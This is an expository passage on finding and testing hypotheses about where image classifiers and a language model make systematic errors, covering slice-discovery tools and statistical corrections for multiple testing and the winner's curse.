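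Whether a hypothesis is true depends on all the images that fit the words. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, write *D* for all the images of one class and Φ for those that match the description. They call the hypothesis correct if

accuracy on *D* − accuracy on Φ > τ.

The threshold τ is the smallest gap that counts, and in their main analysis it is 20 percentage points.

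This condition does not involve the slice itself, so a hypothesis can be false even when it comes from a true error slice. Suppose a detector fails on most stop signs at dusk, and a slice contains 20 photographs of stop signs taken at dusk in the snow. "Stop signs in snow" describes every image in the slice. But Φ also includes snowy photographs taken at noon, and the detector may do well on those. Johnson and colleagues note that a company that believed the snow hypothesis might collect more data in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If dusk were the real problem, these steps would mostly fail to address it.

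### When a slice contains only the mistakes

Even a description of the right property can mislead. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the classifier gets 10% of images of zebras with people wrong. Someone who sees only those errors will think that it always fails on zebras with people. If it also gets 10% of images of zebras without people wrong, the people make no difference to its error rate.

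A milder preference for errors also inflates a slice's error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 200 images of zebras with people wrong. A method that is ten times as likely to include a misclassified image as a correctly classified one might return all 20 errors and 18 of the 180 correct images. The error rate is 53% in that slice but 10% across all 200 images.

The slice lacks the images that would correct the impression, so studying it more closely doesn't help. One remedy is to add those images, as *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does for object detectors. The tool first clusters only the detector's errors. It then adds correct detections that are about as close to an error in the cluster as the errors are to each other, and estimates the detector's performance from the enlarged group. This works only as well as the embedding places similar images together.

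### A study of 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of photographs in which the network had missed the object. The errors in all 60 slices were natural rather than planted.

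The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without being told which source a slice came from. The screen showed the top 20 images of a slice, with red borders around the errors. Participants wrote one description that fitted as many of the images as possible, marked the images it fitted and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people described each slice, which produced 180 descriptions in total.

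To check a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that fit it, without knowing which method had produced the slice. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP rated closest to "a photo of" the object. All the photographs came from the same pool as the slices, so the test shows whether the hypothesis holds across that pool, but not whether it holds for photographs from elsewhere.

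The researchers found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the hypotheses, and 70 of those hypotheses (51%) were correct. The first column of figures below gives this main result, and the other two give the results when the researchers changed the test.

| Source of the slice | Correct, main test | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, with a stricter search |
|---|---|---|---|
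| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The changes matter because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views first. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. In the main test, both groups of photographs have this bias, so it partly cancels out. In the second test, only the photographs matching the hypothesis have it, so fewer hypotheses pass. The stricter search looks for photographs that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone, and finds harder ones. Whether a hypothesis counts as correct therefore depends a good deal on how one searches for test images, though the order of the three sources stayed the same.

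In the main test, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). Domino's lead over PlaneSpot is surprising, since PlaneSpot had found more of the planted slices in COCO. One possible reason is that Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings, and the researchers also used CLIP to find the test images. This could favour descriptions of things that CLIP represents well.

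The share of correct hypotheses would be 39% if all 44 untested hypotheses were false and 63% if all were true. The untested hypotheses are probably not a random sample. About 10 came from the random errors and 16 or 17 from each of the two methods, perhaps because people wrote more specific descriptions for the discovered slices and fewer photographs matched those descriptions.

The study is also small, with 15 students, one network and five everyday objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might describe slices better, because they know the material, or worse, because the differences are subtler. Still, the study checks whether the descriptions are true, which earlier evaluations mostly didn't do.

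### Coherent slices can produce false hypotheses

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. Researchers have often treated this kind of coherence as a sign that a method works. For example, d'Eon and colleagues argued that Spotlight was better than a competing method partly because the examples in each of the other method's slices seemed to have little in common.

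But among the hypotheses for Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the number of matching images hardly predicted which ones were correct (rank correlation 0.06, *p* = 0.60). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses for these slices. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.25, so coherence might help a little, but it isn't a substitute for testing.

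Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods tend to pick out unrepresentative samples of errors, as in the zebra example. Vague descriptions may also contribute. "Broccoli with other food" might fit all 20 images in a slice, but it would also fit so many other photographs of broccoli that the network's accuracy on them would be close to average.

People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For one PlaneSpot slice, for example, all three wrote that the network does badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed from one another.

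Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent. Descriptions were equivalent only if they picked out exactly the same images, so "children eating broccoli" would not count as equivalent to "broccoli and small children". However, only one annotator had to judge a pair equivalent for it to count, and the two agreed on just 26 of the 48 pairs that did.

The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, people who could write freely often named two groups for one slice, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group, so two people who noticed the same two groups could have picked different ones. Several participants asked to see more than the top 20 images, and one wanted to search for other photographs to check a description. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people do this and that also look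 for images that contradict a hypothesis.

### Matching images to text

Programs can also write the descriptions. CLIP places images and text in the same embedding space, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits a group of images by comparing their embeddings. Domino uses CLIP to describe its slices with phrases built from fixed templates. Yan and colleagues argue that such templates are too inflexible to explain many errors. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic descriptions of slices were often nonsensical.

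Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, start with words instead of images. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so DrML can test what label such a classifier returns for a sentence instead of a photograph.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's text embeddings lie in a different region of the space from its image embeddings. But the offset between the two is roughly constant. Suppose the embedding of each image is *x* = *y* + *g*, where *y* is the embedding of its caption and *g* is the same for every pair. A linear classifier scores an image by *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is its list of weights. If *w* is at right angles to *g*, then *w*·*g* = 0, so

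*w*·*x* + *b* = *w*·*y* + *b*,

and the classifier gives the caption the same score as the image. The researchers prove that a certain kind of linear classifier behaves this way when the offset is exactly constant and at right angles to the image embeddings. In practice the match is looser. A classifier trained to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs had an average F1 score of 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average embedding from each kind of input raised the score on captions to 0.62.

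To look for error slices, the user lists characteristics that might matter, and DrML combines them into sentences such as "a photo of a [species] on the ocean". It ranks the combinations by the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. The accuracy predicted from text was 33% for waterbirds on land and 70% for landbirds on water, compared with 32% and 65% on real images.

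In another test, the classifier had to tell triangles from squares after training on only orange triangles and green squares. DrML correctly predicted that the classifier would do badly on green triangles and orange squares. It also predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles, but the classifier got 99% of the actual images right. The paper counts pink triangles as a correctly identified error slice, although the results on images show that they were not one. This may be partly because a classifier can choose the right label even when it gives that label a fairly low probability. Slices found through text therefore still need to be checked against images.

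DrML can test combinations of characteristics that appear in no available photograph, such as an object in a colour missing from the data. But somebody has to think of the characteristics first, and some, such as texture and an object's orientation, are hard to put into words.

### Language models that propose hypotheses

LADDER, by Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, uses a language model to suggest characteristics that nobody has listed. It works on one class at a time:

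1. The program learns to convert the classifier's internal values for an image into an embedding of the kind CLIP uses.
2. It averages these embeddings separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference should reflect what the correct images have and the errors lack.
3. It retrieves the sentences closest to this difference from a collection of image captions or radiology reports, 200 for ordinary photographs and 100 for medical images.
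4. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the sentences, but not the images, and suggests characteristics that the classifier may depend on. For each characteristic, it also writes sentences to test with.
5. The program scores every image of the class by its similarity to the test sentences. Images with low scores should lack the characteristic. If their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the rate for the class, they form an error slice.

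LADDER assigns images to a group based on their scores before counting the errors. The group can therefore include correctly classified images, which helps with the zebra problem.

For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o suggested tubes as one of the characteristics. LADDER reports that the classifier was right on about 98% of pneumothoraces with chest tubes and 31% of those without. These figures depend on the similarity scores, which LADDER computes from the classifier's internal values. An X-ray with internal values typical of pneumothorax might therefore score highly for chest tubes even if it shows no tube, which would exaggerate the gap. In the paper's repair experiments, the classifier was right on 60% of pneumothorax patients without tubes before any repair, which suggests that this may have happened.

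Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model written lists of patient and scanner data for mammograms. It suggested that errors might be related to age and to how the images were stored. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between two ways of storing the images. This evidence is easier to trust because the researchers checked both suggestions against recorded values instead of similarity scores.

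LADDER also includes a step meant to repair the classifier. For each hypothesis, it labels images as having or lacking the characteristic, selects a balanced set and retrains the classifier's last layer on it, producing one repaired version per hypothesis. For a new image, LADDER uses the version whose hypothesis has the highest similarity score. The table compares accuracy on the weakest group before repair, after LADDER, and after DFR, a method that also retrains the last layer but requires people to label the characteristic.

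| Data | Before repair | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair in CelebA | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms, RSNA | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms, VinDr | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER doesn't need hand-made labels for the characteristics, so matching DFR would be useful. However, a successful repair doesn't prove that the hypothesis identified the cause. The improvement may not depend much on the language model, at least for Waterbirds. Another team later repeated LADDER's repair and got 89.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.8% for a simpler repair based on Domino's slices. For blond hair, LADDER did better, with 87.8% compared with 82.7%.

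That comparison comes from *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which presents a method from Apple designed mainly for programs that find or outline objects in images. The method generates hypotheses in two ways. First, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads a description of the task and lists ways a detector might fail, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Second, a model that handles both images and text describes objects in a sample of the data, and a language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses.

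Another such model, Qwen2.5-VL, then considers each object and answers whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD turns its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

match = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as objects match it more closely. It takes only the objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a line to the errors in successive stretches of the list. The steepest slope must exceed 0.2. For instance, GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes it easier for a chance pattern to pass, but a rank correlation corrected for multiple tests gave similar results.

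To evaluate GH-ESD, three computer vision researchers examined the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 error slices for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which examples belonged to these slices and to a similar set of slices for outlining. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, and 74% of them matched one of the researchers' slices, covering 90% of the slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations, and 36% of them matched, covering 71% of the slices.

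This evaluation probably makes GH-ESD look better than it is, for two reasons. Gemini judged which descriptions matched and had also written many of the hypotheses. The team also replaced all errors outside the chosen slices with correct answers, so the benchmark contains none of the one-off mistakes that a real detector makes.

The team also retrained a detector with more weight on images that matched the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

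### Words from medical reports and records

Hospital images often come with text about the individual patient. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use this text both to find slices and to describe them. They convert the X-ray, the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with the image into embeddings, join these and cluster them with Domino's method.

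One way to describe a slice is to score each word by TF-IDF, which measures how often the word occurs in a text and how rare it is across all the texts. The explanation consists of the words whose average score in the slice most exceeds their average score among correctly classified images of the same class.

The team tested this by training classifiers with planted weaknesses, using 1,000 training and 300 test images at a time and repeating each experiment 100 times. The best combination of inputs depended on the weakness:

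| Planted weakness | Images only | Images, reports and technical data | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices associated with healthy lungs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and technical data) |
| Few side views of enlarged hearts in training | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.91 (technical data only) |
| Wrong labels on 30% of abnormal front views | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 (reports and technical data) |

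The figures are precision-at-10. The technical data did so well on side views because it records the direction of each X-ray, so the clustering's inputs included something close to the answer. On the wrong labels, the technical data alone scored only 0.36, and more than half of those runs produced no valid slice. Adding more kinds of information can therefore make the search worse, and someone with a real classifier wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose.

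The words were often helpful. For devices, they included "tube" and "line", and for side views the most distinctive word was "lateral". For front views with wrong labels, however, "portable" kept appearing. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because portable X-ray machines usually take front views. But someone who didn't know about the planted weakness might well have blamed the errors on the portable machines or the condition of the patients who need them.

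### What an outside language model adds

A language model can supply relevant words that nobody put on a list. LADDER's suggestions for pneumothorax included loculated pneumothorax, in which the air is trapped in a pocket. A tagging program with a fixed vocabulary might well lack that term. But an image classifier receives only the pixels, while a radiologist writing a report can also use the patient's history and earlier scans. A word from the reports that is associated with the errors may therefore describe something visible in the image, or a kind of patient whose images are difficult for another reason.

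LADDER draws on the classifier more directly than most of these methods, because it chooses its sentences using the classifier's internal values. But translating those values into CLIP's embedding can introduce details the classifier doesn't use. For example, LADDER's hypotheses for waterbirds mentioned boats as well as lakes. It could produce both even if the classifier responded only to large areas of water, since captions that mention boats usually describe water too.

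VISLIX also uses language models to explain individual errors. In one case, a car detector mistook three barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar for a car, and Yan and colleagues think it probably did so because the barrels were in the sidecar. LLaVA answers questions about such an image, and GPT-3.5 generates follow-up questions for up to ten rounds before writing an explanation. Neither model has access to the detector's internal workings, so the explanation is an informed guess based on the picture. One way to check it would be to show the detector the same barrels somewhere else.

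GH-ESD scored 0.62 using only the failures that Gemini listed from the task description and its general knowledge, 0.21 using only hypotheses drawn from the data, and 0.73 using both. The benchmark may favour Gemini's guesses, because the researchers who defined its slices have much the same general knowledge about what makes an object hard to recognise. Gemini's list would be the same for any two detectors with the same task description, so only comparing it with a detector's errors can show which items apply to that detector.

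## Telling a real pattern from chance

Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and an analyst has tagged the photographs with 100 characteristics, each present in 100 photographs and none related to the errors. The photographs with a given tag will still rarely have an error rate of exactly 20%, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads.

If the analyst tests each characteristic at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Here, the error rates must differ by about 8 percentage points in either direction. About five of the 100 characteristics will pass, all of them false findings. If the characteristics are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Chung and colleagues note that the chance is 34% with only eight tests, and a search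 through combinations can involve thousands of tests.

Some of the error slices that HiBug2 found for its bear classifier may have had only ten images, and a slice that small can look weak by chance. If the classifier is right on 78% of all images, a ten-image slice with no real weakness has about a 5% chance of containing five or more errors, which is enough to count as an error slice.

### Why the largest difference is exaggerated

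In the example with 100 tags, the largest difference will exceed 11 points about half the time, even though every true difference is zero. An analyst who reports only the top result would therefore report a sizeable effect for a characteristic that is unrelated to the errors.

Ranking slices by their measured differences also exaggerates real differences. Each measured difference is the true difference plus chance error, so the top-ranked slices tend to be ones where chance made the difference look larger. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is worst for small slices, whose error rates vary most by chance.

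Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers search for patients whom a treatment harms. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, simulated trials to measure it. They measured the treatment's effect with the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly treated and untreated patients suffer an event such as a relapse. A ratio above 1 means the treatment does harm. In one simulation, the treatment had no effect in one subgroup and helped everyone else. Three search methods nevertheless declared a harmed subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of the trials. The usual analysis of these subgroups overstated the hazard ratio by 57% to 63%.

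In another simulation, the subgroup truly benefited, with a hazard ratio of 0.75, but one search method reported an average of 1.59 in trials of 500 patients. These figures may not carry over to classifiers, but the cause of the bias does, because a slice search also picks groups for their extreme results.

León and Anderson estimate the exaggeration and subtract it:

1. They estimate the treatment effect in every candidate subgroup.
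2. They give the patients random weights, which shifts all the estimates at once.
3. They pick a winner again from the shifted estimates and record how much the random shift helped it.
4. They repeat this thousands of times and subtract the average help from the reported effect.

In the simulation with no harm, the correction brought the average error to between −10% and +7%. In the simulation with a true benefit, it cut the overstatement from 111% to about 18%. It makes the reported effect more realistic but doesn't reduce the number of false subgroups a search finds.

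It also needs a fixed list of candidates and a search that ranks them by the quantity it reports. An analyst with a fixed list of tags could apply the same idea to error rates. It fits clustering methods such as Domino less well, because their groups would change whenever the weights changed.

### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* shows how large an error-rate difference chance can produce in the data. The analyst keeps the errors as they are, shuffles a characteristic's yes-or-no values among the examples and recalculates the difference. The *p*-value is the share of all possible shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

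Suppose four of ten photographs show snow, and a classifier gets three of those four and one of the other six wrong. The error rate is 75% with snow and 17% without, a difference of 58 points. Shuffling the "snow" tags among the photographs shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. There are 210 ways to place the four tags. In 25 of them, at least three of the tagged photographs are misclassified, and in another 15 none are, which gives a difference of 67 points in the other direction. The *p*-value is therefore 40/210, or 0.19, so a difference of 58 points could easily be chance. With 80 photographs in each group, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one in a billion shuffles.

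The test assumes that if the characteristic doesn't matter, the errors could equally have fallen on any of the examples. This can fail when several images come from one patient. The chest X-ray collection used for the chest drain finding averages more than three images per patient. If the network misses a collapsed lung in one image, it may well miss it in the same patient's next image, and both may lack a drain. Shuffling the images separately treats them as independent evidence and makes the *p*-value too small. A better test would keep each patient's images together when shuffling.

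### Rules for many tests

The *maximum-statistic rule* extends the permutation test to a whole list of characteristics. The analyst shuffles the errors among the examples, leaves the tags in place and records the largest difference for any characteristic. After many shuffles, they report only the characteristics whose real difference exceeds this recorded maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. In the example with 100 tags, the cut-off rises from about 8 points to about 15. Because the tags stay in place, the rule accounts for overlap between them, so the cut-off would be much lower for 100 nearly identical tags than for 100 unrelated ones.

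This is a strict standard, since it aims to avoid even one false finding. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* allows some, as long as they make up a small share of what the analyst reports. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *r* for which

*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *q* × *r* / *L*,

where *L* is the number of characteristics and *q* is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then reports the first *r* characteristics. With *L* = 100 and *q* = 0.10, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and so on. If the four smallest *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.0025, 0.0028 and 0.0038, and no later one meets its limit, the procedure reports all four. The second *p*-value is above its own limit of 0.002, but the fourth is below 0.004, and that is enough. A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many audits, so a particular list of four could contain no false findings or several.

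Both methods need the full list of candidates in advance. Slice Finder creates new candidates as it searches, so Chung and colleagues use *alpha-investing*. The search starts with a budget for false findings, such as 0.05. Each test uses some of it, and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on every test, so an early test that finds nothing significant leaves little or nothing for later tests. Chung and colleagues chose this policy because they expect most of the true findings to be among the largest slices, which Slice Finder tests first.

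Another weakness of Slice Finder is that it tests only slices that have already reached a minimum effect size on the same data. In the example with 100 tags, if an analyst dropped every tag with a difference below 8 points and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the five or so that remained, all of them would pass at *q* = 0.05, because the procedure would ignore the other 95. Slice Finder's filter has much the same effect on small slices. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues use in some experiments, a slice of 25 records that reaches the minimum will usually be significant at the 5% level. The filter does little harm in slices with thousands of records, because chance would hardly ever produce an effect that large.

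The most direct protection is a *held-out check*, in which the analyst searches for patterns in one part of the data and measures them again in a part not used in the search. The luck that put a slice at the top doesn't carry over, so the selection doesn't bias the second measurement. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step. If the analyst tests 100 slices on the held-out data, some will also look bad there by chance, and picking the worst of them brings back the winner's curse.

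| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | The chance of a false finding for one characteristic | The errors could have fallen on any example |
| Maximum-statistic rule | The chance of any false finding on the list | The same, plus further conditions if some associations are real |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The average share of false findings among those reported | Valid *p*-values for all candidates, either independent or positively related |
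| Alpha-investing | The expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings | A valid *p*-value at each step, given the earlier results |
| Held-out check | Exaggeration due to the search | New examples from the same source, used only once |

### JANUS: shuffled characteristics and a held-out check

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine shuffling with a held-out check in a procedure called JANUS. They tested it on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of an image classifier, but the same statistics apply because each answer is still either right or wrong.

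JANUS starts with a fixed list of *L* characteristics and splits the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set. On the discovery set, it creates *K* decoys, which are copies of characteristics with their yes-or-no values shuffled. For any cut-off τ, it counts the real characteristics with an error-rate difference of at least τ in either direction, *R*(τ), and the decoys that do as well, *D*(τ). The estimated share of false findings is

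(*L* / *K*) × *D*(τ) / *R*(τ).

JANUS uses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is at most 10%. It confirms a characteristic if the difference on the held-out set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The first audit had 160 questions with known structure. In each one, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions required one lookup, from project to code, and the other half required three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 58 questions wrong. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions.

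JANUS tested ten characteristics, five basic ones and five combinations, and confirmed six. Five of the six, all involving long chains, had higher error rates. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported rates, compares each combination with the remaining long-chain questions.

| Confirmed characteristic | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Other long-chain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
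| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | – |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Long chain, indirect question and misleading rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 63.3% |
| Long chain and misleading rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 67.5% |
| Long chain and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 72.5% |

The model did slightly better on long chains with misleading rows than on other long chains, and clearly better on long chains with tables written as running text. JANUS confirmed these combinations as high-error patterns only because it compared them with all other questions, most of which had short chains. The audit's five high-error patterns therefore amount to one finding, and Repantis and colleagues also describe the five as a common pattern. The sixth characteristic had a lower error rate. The model got 22.5% of questions wrong when the rows it needed were near the ends of their tables,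 compared with 50% otherwise.

The other two audits used the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model missed 66 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 59 of 115 LongBench v2 questions. JANUS tested seven characteristics on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2 and confirmed none. SliceLine, by contrast, found groups of LongBench v2 questions with error rates of 85% to 93%.

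In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions whose documents were dense in named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than other questions in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the held-out set. The *p*-value was 0.008 before correction and 0.28 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 34 candidate characteristics. The smaller difference in the held-out set is what one would expect from the winner's curse, though it doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

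### Is JANUS better than a standard test?

Repantis and colleagues ran standard tests on the same data with the same held-out check. Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate confirmed the same six characteristics in the first audit and none in the others. The maximum-statistic rule confirmed three of the six. An uncorrected 5% test on each characteristic confirmed only four, fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg, because Benjamini–Hochberg's limit for the sixth-smallest of ten *p*-values is 0.06. Two of the six were therefore not significant at the 5% level in the discovery set, so the support for them is fairly weak.

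The researchers then shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every reported pattern was false. With the held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg reported at least one pattern in 1.4% to 1.6% of the shuffled audits. JANUS did so in 3.3% with the first audit's settings, 2.6% with MuSiQue's and 8.5% with LongBench v2's. Without the held-out check, JANUS's rate with LongBench v2's settings was 23%, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

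The high figure for LongBench v2 comes partly from having too few decoys. JANUS can report a characteristic if its difference is larger than every decoy's, because the estimated share of false findings is then zero. If all the differences were independent, the largest difference among 41 real characteristics would exceed those of all 100 decoys 29% of the time (41/141). Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the share of shuffled audits with a confirmed pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini–Hochberg, and these results give little reason to prefer it.

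### What a null result can rule out

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference. To measure it, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one characteristic raised the error rate from a base of 40%. Each characteristic was present in about half the examples. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the characteristic that raised the error rate.

| Audit settings | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
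|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables (160 questions) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (150 questions) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115 questions) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Most developers would care a great deal about a characteristic that raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, but these audits would miss it more than 90% of the time. The null results on the two benchmarks are therefore very weak evidence that moderate weaknesses are absent.

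JANUS confirms a difference only if it is at least 10 points in the held-out data, so more data would help confirm only true differences larger than that. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured one will fall below 10 about half the time, however many examples there are. If the true difference is 5 points, adding data makes confirmation less likely.

For larger differences, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of held-out examples:

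*n* ≈ *z*² / (δ − *c*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/π + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − π)].

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the error rates without and with the characteristic, δ is their difference, *c* is the 10-point minimum, π is the share of examples with the characteristic, and *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. If the error rates are 40% and 55%, the check needs about 280 held-out examples when half of them have the characteristic and about 780 when a tenth do, in addition to the discovery set.

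Even a large audit can contain groups too small to support firm conclusions. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of about 50,000 admissions. It scored 158 patient groups by how much the models' performance differed and how many patients died. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Of the groups that stood out statistically, only heart patients as a whole, with a score of 0.193, were numerous enough. The score measures disagreement between models, not errors, but a ranking by error rate would have the same weakness.

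### Guarantees for every group at once

Analysts often want to look at many groups and then discuss whichever seem important. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it is only reliable for a group chosen in advance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all the groups simultaneously, so analysts can choose which groups to discuss after seeing the results.

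They use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again by drawing examples at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed. For each new sample, they measure how far each group's result moves from its original value and record the largest movement. Small groups move most, so the method first rescales the movements by group size. The value that the largest movement stays below in 95% of the samples sets the margin for every group. With the settings they recommend, a group's margin is proportional to

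1 / √(the group's share of the data),

so a group with 4% of the data has twice the margin of one with 16%. For groups below a minimum size, 1% of the data in their experiments, the margin grows much faster.

The method can handle very large collections of groups. In one test, a program predicted ranges meant to contain the true value of a number 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 examples to check the predictions across 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input variable. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

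The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population and that the collection of groups isn't too complex, which allows simple ranges and combinations of a few conditions but not arbitrary sets of images. It is also exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once in 90% of trials did so in 81% of trials with 200 examples and 88% with 1,600.

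Cherian and Candès limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate that a classifier works well on a group, because such a certificate could leave people exposed to a bad classifier. For warnings about a group, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because a false warning mostly leads to an unnecessary investigation. The groups overlap, which can be a problem for this procedure, but Cherian and Candès prove that it still works in large samples when the outcome is simply right or wrong and the comparison rate is known in advance.

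They applied the warnings to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups by race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate among African-American defendants. The new analysis flagged the younger African-American defendants, along with nearly every other group under 25.

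For infinite collections of groups, Cherian and Candès recommend using half of the data to find a short list of groups and the other half to test them. The same approach suits slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's errors to form their groups.

### Groups with fewer than 25 members

Combining even a few characteristics can produce tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produces 32 groups, of which eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. If a model is wrong about three of six patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from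 about 12% to 88%.

Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other". *Structured regression* instead borrows information from related groups. It models a group's error rate, or another measure of performance, as an overall level plus adjustments for race, age and gender and one for the specific combination. Herlihy and colleagues choose the adjustments θ to minimise

Σ (estimate for group − measured rate for group)² / σ² + λ Σ |θ|,

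where σ² is the variance of the group's measured rate. The first part keeps the estimates close to the measured rates, and small groups count for less because their rates vary more. The second part penalises adjustments. If λ is zero, the method returns the measured rates, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose λ by checking which value best predicts data left out of the fit.

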